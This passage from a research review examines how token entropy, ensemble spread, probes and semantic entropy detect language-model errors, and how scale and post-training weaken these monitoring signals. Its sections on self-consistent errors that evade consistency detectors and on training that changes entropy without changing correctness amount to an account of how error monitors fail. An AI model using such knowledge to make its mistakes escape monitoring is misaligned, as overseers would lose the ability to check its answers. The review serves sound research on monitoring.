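We can't tell from a falling average whether a signal still identifies the contexts where a model is ignorant. Testing this requires the true distribution for each context, which is unknown, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's prediction in its place. They defined a smaller model's ignorance in each context as the divergence between the two models' predictions.

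They then tried to predict this ignorance from a single model's entropy, from the ensemble spread, and from a linear probe on one model's hidden states. The score is R², the share of the variation in ignorance between contexts that the prediction explains. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting the average for every context scores 0. The table gives results for the largest models tested in each family, on 1,280 contexts not used for fitting.

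| Models | Stand-in for the truth | Spread | Entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 405 million | MPT-30B | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide, 598 million | OLMo-7B | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen pair, 14 billion each | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi, 9.7 billion | Delphi 25B | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Spread beat entropy in all four model families, and its advantage appeared at the larger sizes. This is the most direct evidence that entropy becomes a worse guide to ignorance than spread as models grow. But spread could have overtaken entropy by improving, so this does not prove that entropy itself got worse.

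The comparison also favours spread. In each context, the members' average ignorance equals their spread plus the divergence between the stand-in and their combined prediction, so spread is part of the quantity it is used to predict. Spread also draws on two or three models, while the entropy comes from only one. Any mistake that the stand-in shares with the smaller models does not count as ignorance. This is a particular concern for Qwen, whose stand-in is from the same generation as one member of the pair.

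In the character-level models, entropy outperformed spread at every size. The largest one tested had only 51 million parameters, and the identity suggests why entropy might do well at that scale. The researchers estimate that ignorance still made up about half of the loss of a model this size, even after more training than the tested models had received, so ambiguity would obscure it less. This explanation is untested, and the character-level models also differ from the others in vocabulary and training text.

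### Why did the probes score below zero?

The negative scores result from poorly fitted probes and do not show that hidden states lack information about ignorance. A probe with all its weights at zero could still predict the average and score about 0, so a score of −1.6 means that the fitted weights made the predictions much worse.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted each probe on 1,152 contexts, a small number for the task, and used another 384 to choose the layer and decide when to stop training. A linear probe on a large model can have several weights for every fitting example, so it easily learns chance patterns in its training data. The researchers state that their comparison holds only for this amount of data and this fitting procedure. It is therefore fair evidence that spread works better than probes when labels are scarce, but we can learn little from it about what the hidden states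 contain.

Older work suggests that they contain a good deal. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, also used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They selected tokens on which Meta's LLaMA 7B had an entropy between 2 and 3, then checked the entropy of LLaMA 65B on the same tokens. They attributed the smaller model's uncertainty to ignorance if the larger model was nearly certain, and to ambiguity if the larger model's entropy was also between 2 and 3.

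A linear probe on the smaller model's hidden states separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.93 on new Wikipedia articles. Entropy reached only 0.54, as expected, because the researchers had chosen tokens with similar entropy. The probe was trained only on Wikipedia but still reached 0.79 on code.

This task was easier than the later one because the probe made only a yes-or-no distinction and the researchers left out the cases in between. When they included those cases, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%. Their "ambiguous" group also contains facts that the larger model had not learned. Even so, the result shows that two tokens with the same entropy can leave different traces in the hidden states, at least in models from 2023.

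Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. They put one of the model's own candidate tokens into the prompt as a hint and checked whether the model copied it, expecting it to copy more readily where it lacked knowledge. The AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.71 for LLaMA 7B and 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, and the method was close to chance on Pythia. Capability may not explain the drop between the two LLaMA models, because the 30B model was also much closer in size to its 65B stand-in.

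### What an ensemble costs

Measuring spread properly takes several models, each trained from scratch, so an ensemble of three takes three times as much compute to train and run as one of its members. A developer could use the same compute for a single larger model instead. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that most ensembles predicted text worse than a larger model given the same compute. In one DataDecide comparison, a pair of models with 371 million parameters each tied with a single 598-million-parameter model that took the same compute to train. They predict that ensembles will eventually do better, but for Pythia pairs trained on a fixed amount of data, they put the crossover above 2.9 trillion parameters per member.

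A cheaper method is late branching, in which the members share the first part of their training and then see the remaining data in different orders. They also share whatever they learned before the split, including its mistakes. In the character-level models, the lost share of the spread roughly followed

lost share = 0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Branching halfway through training saves a quarter of the compute needed to train two models but loses about 63% of the spread. Branching with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. The members' final weights also remain similar, with a correlation of at least 0.94 in pairs that branched after 62.5% of training.

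LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs even fewer computing resources. It freezes a trained model and fits small additional matrices, so the members of an ensemble can share nearly all their weights. LoRA pairs built on a late checkpoint had only 9% to 18% of the spread of independent pairs. Their combined predictions were also worse than those of one model that had continued its ordinary training. Low spread in a LoRA ensemble is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

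The researchers also tried to make the members differ more by rewarding a late branch for disagreeing with its parent. Spread more than doubled, but the members' individual predictions got worse by nearly the same amount, so there was almost no net benefit.

Another option is to pair two existing generations of a model, as in the Qwen pairs. This requires no new training, but running both takes about twice as much compute as running one, and their token vocabularies have to match. The two will also disagree partly because one generation is better than the other, which makes it harder to tell which model lacks the knowledge.

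### From next tokens to wrong answers

Most of this evidence is about predicting the next token in existing text. Neither Ravanbakhsh and colleagues nor Ahdritz and colleagues tested whether their signals detect a model's wrong answers. A model's ignorance about which phrase a writer would choose need not lead to a factual error, and an ordinary web page contains many such choices. The decline of entropy relative to spread may therefore be larger or smaller on the errors an overseer cares about.

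*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber et al., 2025) applies the same decomposition to whole answers, grouped by meaning. When a question has only one correct answer, the true entropy is zero and ignorance is −log of the probability the model gives to that answer. High entropy then guarantees some ignorance, because it means that no answer, including the correct one, has a high probability.

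Low entropy offers only a probabilistic guarantee. An entropy of at most 0.325 means that some answer has a probability of at least 0.9, but that answer may be wrong. If a model's average loss is 0.2 and 80% of its answers have entropy this low, their bound implies that at least 89% of those answers are correct. If the loss is 0.1 and 90% of answers have low entropy, the figure rises to 95%. On questions like these, low entropy becomes a more reliable sign of a correct answer as the model learns more. But the guarantee applies to low-entropy answers as a group and doesn't identify which of them are wrong.

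Both guarantees fail when a question has several correct answers. If a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the question may have two equally common answers that the model represents perfectly, or the model may be unable to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation on the model's answer distribution alone can distinguish these cases. The proof does not cover hidden-state probes, which use information outside that distribution.

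To test the problem, they added estimated answer frequencies to two sets of ambiguous questions. One question asks for an essential component of the fire triangle. In their text data, "heat" appeared 31 times, "fuel" 32 times and "oxygen" 25 times, which gives a true entropy of about 1.1. On these questions, the methods they tested, including consistency measures, ensembles and hidden-state probes, estimated the model's ignorance little better than chance. They compared kinds of question, not models of increasing capability, so the result supports the claim that uncertainty signals weaken with capability only if ambiguous questions account for more of a model's uncertainty as it improves.

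Their proof that ensembles fail does not contradict the success of spread on next tokens, because the two papers measure different things. Suppose three models are asked to name a component of the fire triangle, and each is certain of a different one. The average of their predictions is close to the true distribution, so Tomov and colleagues count the ensemble as having almost no ignorance, even though its members disagree completely. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measure the ignorance of the individual members, which is large because each gives no probability to two common answers.

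Neither definition suits error monitoring. All three models answered correctly, yet each counts as highly ignorant under the second definition.

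## What training after pretraining does to token probabilities

Most of the evidence so far comes from base models, but the assistants people use have also gone through post-training. This usually begins with instruction tuning, which trains the model on example requests and answers, using the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining. Developers then apply a method that rewards some answers over others. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from a program that checks the answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem.

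### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Cross-entropy and reward have different optima when a model is uncertain. Suppose that in a group of questions the model cannot tell apart, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. But if each right answer earns a reward of 1, a model that answers A with probability q earns on average

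0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. The reward alone therefore favours complete certainty in an answer that is wrong 40% of the time.

Developers often limit this with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, gives the usual objective, which training tries to maximise:

average reward − β KL(π‖π₀)

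Here π₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, π is the model in training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single question, we can rewrite the objective as

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*), where π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The best new probability of an answer is therefore proportional to its old probability times exp(r(y)/β).

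When there are only two answers, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(reward gap/β). If the probabilities start at 60/40, the more likely answer's reward is higher by 1, and β = 0.5, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.5 × e², or about 11. The split becomes about 92/8.

DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, it raises π/π₀ for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If every comparison in the data favours the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the two ratios move apart, so the loss does not limit the sharpening.

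### When the ranking of errors survives

If the reward gap is the same on every question, sharpening harms calibration but not discrimination. In the example, a 60/40 split becomes 92/8 and a 90/10 split becomes 98.5/1.5, so both confidence values rise but their order stays the same.

A reward based on correctness can also preserve the order. If a calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6, A's average reward is 0.2 higher than B's. If it gives A a probability of 0.9, the difference is 0.8. With β = 0.5, the optimal confidence in A is 69% in the first case and 98% in the second. The model becomes overconfident in both cases, but more likely answers have a larger reward advantage, so its errors still tend to have lower confidence.

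The ranking can fail when the reward favours answers that sound plausible. Suppose a model gives a right answer a probability of 80%, and the reward scores that answer the same as the alternative, so training leaves the probability at 80%. On another question, the model gives 60% to a wrong answer that reads better than the right one, and a reward gap of 1 raises this to 92%. A monitor that checks the least probable answer first would have started with the wrong answer before training, but would start with the right one afterwards. This risk has some empirical support. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) cites earlier evidence that reward models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

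### Repairing calibration with a temperature

Early studies looked mainly at calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that their RLHF models seemed badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 made them fairly well calibrated on several tests. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's calibration error rose after post-training. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) note in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that OpenAI did not analyse how the distribution of confidence values had changed.

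Dividing the logits by a temperature exactly undoes post-training only if post-training multiplied the logarithm of every probability ratio by the same factor. A constant reward gap adds the same amount to each logarithm. In the example, a temperature of 5.9 returns the 92/8 split to its original 60/40, but it turns the 98.5/1.5 split into 67/33 rather than the original 90/10. No single temperature corrects both questions, so a fitted temperature can improve average calibration and still leave errors at particular confidence levels.

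Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Meta's Llama 2 70B, and that temperature scaling only partly corrected this. Temperature scaling lowered the chat model's calibration error from 0.266 to 0.189 on SciQ, a set of science questions, but only from 0.405 to 0.361 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

Part of the shortfall may come from how they estimated confidence, which was as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. If all ten agree, the estimate is 1 and every other answer has an estimated probability of zero, so no temperature can lower the estimate. The model's actual token probabilities might have been easier to correct.

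### Instruction tuning and the chat format

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) took LLaMA 7B through instruction tuning and RLHF and studied the effect of each separately. They measured the model's calibration on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia passages and multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, and the harm usually grew with each pass through the data. The harm was greatest with Alpaca, a dataset that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. It was smaller with a more varied dataset written by volunteers, and smaller again when the researchers used LoRA instead of retraining all the weights.

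The argument that cross-entropy rewards calibration applies only to text like the training text. Three passes over a small, repetitive dataset can therefore fit that dataset well and leave the model miscalibrated elsewhere. The harm grew with each pass, which is consistent with this explanation. It may also reconcile the result with the Mistral 7B comparison, in which the version trained on example answers stayed better calibrated than the DPO version.

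In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, RLHF did not significantly harm calibration any further. This is only weak evidence that RLHF preserves calibration, because they used LoRA for the RLHF stage, had GPT-4 rank the answers instead of people, and started from the model that instruction tuning had already harmed most.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues examined another possible cause, the chat template, which is the set of markers that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. They compared base and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and ran each post-trained model with and without its template. The table gives the ECE of the probabilities for the answer letters.

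| Model | Base | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training and the template both made the models more accurate but less calibrated. On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points and the template added another 2.7. Accuracy rose by 3.7 points with post-training and 1.1 with the template. In each family, the larger post-trained model was better calibrated than the smaller one.

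The template also affects how models judge answers that appear to be their own. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models could not distinguish text they had written from text someone else had supplied. A chat template labels each piece of text as the model's or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. The average P(True) was 15.8 points higher in the assistant's turn, and ECE was 9.8 points higher. When the models instead chose a phrase between "very low" and "very high", their confidence differed by 26.8 points.

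The researchers tested all four options in both the user's turn and the assistant's turn, so many of the answers in the assistant's turn were ones the model would not have chosen. Position alone is therefore enough to raise the model's confidence in an answer. Moving the answer into the user's turn reduces the overconfidence without retraining. But if the assistant's turn raises confidence about equally for right and wrong answers, the move improves calibration without helping a monitor rank right answers above wrong ones.

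### How confidence rises during reinforcement learning

The formula for π* describes where training would end if it ran to completion. Tomihari explains how confidence can rise before then. Different texts tend to produce final hidden states that point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.61 in Pythia 2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5 3B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The logits are W h, where h is the final hidden state, so a change to W that raises a token's logit in one context tends to raise it in others.

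Suppose the model samples a token and the answer earns a positive reward. Tomihari proves that, if no hidden states point in opposing directions, the part of the update that acts through W favours that token most in every context. Models most often sample tokens that already have high probability, so these updates tend to raise those probabilities further. In experiments with reinforcement learning against a reward model, entropy fell during training. The proof does not cover the other part of each update, which changes the hidden states.

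*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports token probabilities for right and wrong answers separately, before and after RLVR. The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Before training, right answers had a higher mean log-probability per token than wrong ones. Training raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap.

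Jin and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised entropy. Penalising entropy made overconfidence worse, while rewarding it reduced overconfidence. Across four settings, the runs that lost the most entropy were also the most overconfident. Because the researchers changed the entropy term deliberately, these runs are stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation across unrelated models would be.

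The gap between the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers can narrow without the ranking getting worse. Suppose the averages are −0.30 and −0.40, and each group is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10. The AUROC is 0.76. If training moves the averages to −0.06 and −0.08 and shrinks both standard deviations to 0.02, the gap falls by four fifths but the AUROC is still 0.76. Log-probabilities cannot exceed zero, so some compression is likely as confidence rises. The narrower gap is therefore only suggestive evidence of worse discrimination.

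The loss of entropy also depends on the training settings. GRPO limits the benefit of raising a token's probability in a single round of updates. When Jin and colleagues raised this limit from 20% to 28%, unlikely tokens in successful answers could gain more probability, and entropy rose instead of collapsing. Less varied training data generally led to lower entropy. Developers' training choices can therefore give two models with similar accuracy very different token probabilities.

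### Separating size, post-training and reasoning

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares the calibration and discrimination of 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. Its token-probability score is the exponential of the mean token log-probability over the whole response, which includes a short explanation.

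The Qwen3 models allow the cleanest comparison. Each post-trained model can answer in a standard mode or in a thinking mode, where it first writes out longer reasoning. Both modes use the same weights, so any difference between them comes from the extra reasoning, not from further training.

| Parameters | ECE, base | ECE, standard | ECE, thinking | AUROC, base | AUROC, standard | AUROC, thinking |
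|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.375 | 0.575 | 0.570 | 0.713 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.224 | 0.560 | 0.616 | 0.786 |
| 4 billion | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.142 | 0.573 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| 8 billion | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.072 | 0.565 | 0.572 | 0.785 |
| 14 billion | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.090 | 0.595 | 0.700 | 0.809 |
| 30 billion (3 billion active) | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.080 | 0.558 | 0.733 | 0.791 |

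Post-training worsened the calibration of token probabilities at all six model sizes, as measured by ECE, but improved their ranking at five of them, as measured by AUROC. The paper's text states that post-training improved calibration for every confidence measure, but its full results contradict this for token probabilities. Overconfidence after post-training therefore does not show that a signal has become less useful for finding errors.

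Size had little effect on the ranking in base models. Their AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.60 while accuracy rose from 28% to 60%. In standard mode, AUROC generally rose with size, though unevenly. In thinking mode, it rose up to 4 billion parameters and then levelled off near 0.8. The largest Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters, reached only 0.761 in thinking mode, although it was the most accurate. One result from a model tested with compressed weights is not enough to establish a decline.

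Larger models had lower ECE mostly because they were more accurate, not because they were less confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, the base models' mean confidence was between 0.81 and 0.87 at every size. The same calculation gives 0.92 to 0.95 in standard mode and 0.91 to 0.94 in thinking mode for all but the smallest model. Thinking therefore reduced ECE mainly by raising accuracy. Its higher AUROC is better evidence of an improved signal, because higher accuracy does not automatically raise AUROC.

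Tao and colleagues discarded an average of 17% of responses across models because they could not extract an answer or a confidence value. Reasoning models often reached the length limit before answering, probably more often on hard questions. The thinking results may therefore come from easier questions than the other results, which complicates the comparison.

The high ECE of the base models is compatible with the good calibration that other studies found. For Qwen3 4B, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.043 on MMLU, against 0.324 here. They used the probability of each answer letter, which can serve directly as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. The figure here uses the average probability of the words in an explanation, which measures how predictable the wording is. A fluent explanation can be predictable and still reach a wrong conclusion.

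Other model families show no single trend with size. The AUROC of Llama 3.1 rose from 0.539 at 8 billion parameters to 0.615 at 405 billion. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, AUROC was 0.698 for the smallest model, 0.727 for the middle one and 0.684 for the largest. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning answered 91.5% of questions correctly but had an AUROC of only 0.640. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.085 of its ECE of 0.219.

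Müller and colleagues also found that reasoning models differ from one another. They asked models to answer four sets of multiple-choice questions with a single letter and recorded the probability of that letter. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter. So did two reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral. The thinking version of Qwen3 and models based on DeepSeek-R1 spread their probability more widely, and their calibration was similar to or better than that of base models.

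These differences were more closely associated with the developer than with model size or architecture. Müller and colleagues suggest that the better-calibrated models examine several options in their reasoning, while the others commit to one early. They present this only as a hypothesis because the developers have not disclosed their full training methods. More generally, once the reasoning has concluded "the answer is B", the final letter B is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was wrong, so its probability is a poor measure of whether the model could easily have reasoned its way to another answer.

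They argue that recalibration cannot help once probabilities have collapsed in this way, because the ranking is gone. That is true only if the scores are identical. Confidence values of 0.999 and 0.9999 look alike on a calibration plot, but a monitor can still rank them unless the software rounds both to 1.00. AUROC calculated from unrounded probabilities therefore shows whether a concentrated distribution is still useful.

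### Can training remove entropy without harming accuracy?

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that token entropy is more trustworthy than a model's text because standard training cannot change it independently of correctness. They reason that a model can learn to sound confident while inventing an answer, but its token probabilities are used to choose the answer, so distorting them should also make the answers worse. They leave open whether training designed to defeat the signal could distort the probabilities without this effect.

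The link between capability and entropy is not mathematically necessary. Doubling every logit leaves the most probable token unchanged, so a model that uses greedy decoding gives exactly the same answers, but a 60/40 choice becomes 69/31 and its entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.62 nats. The argument for a link is stronger when the training objective is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, than when it is a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, under which a confident mistake scores the same as a hesitant one.

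The RLVR experiments by Jin and colleagues also count against the strong claim. Ordinary RLVR raised the probabilities of wrong answers while making the model more accurate overall. In another run, the researchers adjusted the entropy reward to keep entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on a mathematics competition still rose, and it ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. A model trained on about 600 problems had lower entropy than one trained on about 17,000, but comparable accuracy. Training can therefore change the level of entropy without a matching change in correctness, even when it isn't designed to defeat monitoring.

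Entropy can still help rank responses after ordinary post-training, though nothing in the training guarantees that it will. Mason and Anand tested four instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 factual questions and 100 prompts designed to make them invent an answer. Entropy had an AUROC of 0.757. Using entropy to select 30% of the responses for a reviewer to check raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%, while selecting by response length raised it to 87.6%. In five other models, with up to 671 billion parameters, entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.88.

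Entropy also fails on some kinds of answers. Mason and Anand found that invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, because a plausible author and year are easy to produce, while a real reference depends on specific details. A monitor that flags high entropy would therefore flag real citations before invented ones.

They also warn that entropy will become less informative as models learn to decline questions they cannot answer, because "I don't know" has low entropy, just as a confident correct answer does. Entropy would then be worse at identifying unanswerable questions, but not necessarily at finding errors, since a justified refusal is not an error.

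## Agreement between repeated answers

Semantic entropy avoids one weakness of token entropy because it ignores differences in wording. But it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it on a wider range of models and questions. The calculation has three steps:

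1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A separate language model makes this judgement.
3. Find the probability p(c) of each group c and compute the entropy −Σ p(c) log p(c), with the sum over all groups.

A group's probability can be calculated from the token probabilities of its answers. Farquhar and colleagues found that using the share of samples in each group instead worked about as well.

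Suppose ten samples answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" as follows.

| Meaning | Wordings | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | "Canberra" (3), "It's Canberra" (2), "The capital is Canberra" (1) | 0.6 |
| Sydney | "Sydney" (2), "It's Sydney" (1) | 0.3 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" (1) | 0.1 |

The entropy over the three meanings is 0.90. The entropy over the six exact wordings is 1.70, so nearly half of the apparent disagreement comes only from phrasing.

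The result depends on how the answers are grouped. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, their grouping model was right for 93% on one dataset and 96% on another. Farquhar and colleagues describe a failure on a question asking when a television service was launched. Some samples gave the full date and others only the year. A full date implies the year, but the year does not imply the full date, so the answers fell into different groups and the entropy was high, although the answers did not conflict.

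Early results gave no sign that semantic entropy weakens as models grow. Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.70 for P(True). Its average for each model was between 0.78 and 0.81. Kuhn and colleagues tested Meta's older OPT models at sizes up to 30 billion parameters and found that semantic entropy's advantage over other methods grew with size. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

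### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect errors that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception.

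This follows from the formula. If all ten sampled answers are "Sydney", they form one group with probability 1 and the entropy is zero, as it would be if all ten were "Canberra". Entropy can't be negative, so an error repeated in every sample can tie with a correct answer but never score as riskier. If ties count as half, the AUROC for separating such errors from correct answers is half the share of correct answers with zero entropy, so it can't exceed 0.5.

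Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors persist as models get larger, while other errors become rarer. They tested nine models on SciQ and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and drew their 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5, which makes repetition more likely. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1, all 15 samples give the more likely answer 21% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of that answer rises to 0.988, and all 15 samples agree 83% of the time. Some errors counted as self-consistent in the study would therefore show disagreement if a monitor sampled at temperature 1.

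To compare the two kinds of error fairly, Tan and colleagues built two test sets, one whose errors were all self-consistent and one whose errors were all inconsistent. Both sets had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers. The table gives the AUROC of each detector for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
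| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Among the detectors that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.36 and 0.54 across four models and both datasets. The AUROC can be slightly above 0.5 if the detector uses new samples or weights the answers by their token probabilities.

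### How the mix of errors changes AUROC

If a share s of a model's errors is self-consistent, and both kinds of error are compared with the same correct answers, then

overall AUROC = s × (AUROC on self-consistent errors) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on other errors)

The next table applies this to the unrounded SciQ scores. The shares are invented to illustrate the effect.

| Self-consistent share of errors | Semantic entropy | Probe trained on SciQ |
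|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 0.84 |

Semantic entropy loses 0.17 and the probe loses about 0.05, even though each detector performs the same as before on each kind of error. Consistency measures are therefore much more sensitive than probes to this change in the mix of errors.

AUROC can fall in this way even as the number of undetected errors falls. Suppose a weak model makes 100 errors, of which 20 are self-consistent, and a stronger model makes the same 20 but only 13 others. If a monitor catches 80% of the inconsistent errors and none of the self-consistent ones, it misses 36 of the weak model's errors and about 23 of the stronger model's, although the share it misses rises from 36% to almost 70%.

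The calculation leaves out two complications. Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, so a single probe trained on both might score differently. A stronger model may also repeat its correct answers more reliably, which would make its remaining inconsistent errors easier to detect. That could offset the effect of the changing mix and may partly explain the flat trend Farquhar and colleagues saw.

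### Does post-training make answers more alike?

Post-training sharpens token probabilities, so repeated answers can become more alike even when the model learns no new facts. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often all sampled answers to a question fall into a single group. This happened on 1.0% of 200 TruthfulQA questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B and on 28.5% with the post-trained version. Semantic entropy is zero on these questions, whether the answer is right or wrong.

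The effect was much smaller in other models. In Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral 7B, the rate was zero in the base model, 1.5% after instruction tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In Tulu-3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, it was zero after instruction tuning and 0.5% (one question out of 200) after DPO and RLVR.

Liu's rates also depend heavily on the method, so the size of the effect in Qwen3 is uncertain, although its direction is clear. The main measure groups answers by the pairs of adjacent letters they share, so it can combine two answers that differ only in one crucial word. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, this measure put all the answers to a question in one group 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a measure based on numerical representations of meaning. In a test on 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% to 8% when Liu raised the limit on answer length from 40 to 200 tokens,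 but on 200 questions with the higher limit, it was 33.5%.

TruthfulQA is also an unfavourable test for semantic entropy, because its questions target misconceptions that models may have learned firmly. Liu computed semantic entropy with three grouping models and got an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.51 on these questions, far below the average that Farquhar and colleagues found on more ordinary questions.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence. It measured how strongly errors were correlated across repeated runs when models were shown one correct and one incorrect answer to each TruthfulQA question. In Tulu-3, DPO raised this correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. RLVR added only 0.03 at the smaller size, which was within the margin of error. Given the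 models' accuracy, these correlations imply that DPO reduced disagreement between two runs from about 20% of questions to 9% for the smaller model, and from about 23% to 9% for the larger one.

DPO had a large effect on Tulu-3 in one experiment and almost none in the other. Liu counted only questions where every answer fell into one group, so the measure would miss a drop from six groups to two. Liu's models also wrote free text, which can vary in more ways than a choice between two options. Both differences could make Liu's measure less sensitive, though neither paper tests them against each other.

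As with sharper token probabilities, higher agreement need not harm the ranking of errors. The harm comes when wrong answers become unanimous too.

A monitor can recover some disagreement by raising the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, Begin and colleagues found that going from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation between runs from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%. At 1.5 the correlation was 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%. Drawing more samples helps less. For N runs whose errors have a correlation of ρ, they estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as

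N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.7, ten runs are equivalent to about 1.4 independent runs, and adding more runs cannot raise that number above 1/0.7, or about 1.43.

### When failures vary between attempts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that larger models' failures were sometimes less consistent, not more. They divided a model's error on each question in two:

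error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how far its individual answers scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. It is 0 when the model always fails in the same way and 1 when its answers scatter around a correct average.

The paper's main results use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but squared error gave similar results and is easier to calculate. Suppose A is the right answer to a multiple-choice question. A model that always answers B has a squared error of 2, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each has a bias² of 0.54 and a variance of 0.66, so its error-incoherence is 0.66/1.20 = 0.55. The entropy over answers is 0 for the first model and 1.09 nats for the second. Error-incoherence therefore indicates how much of a model's error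 repeated sampling could reveal.

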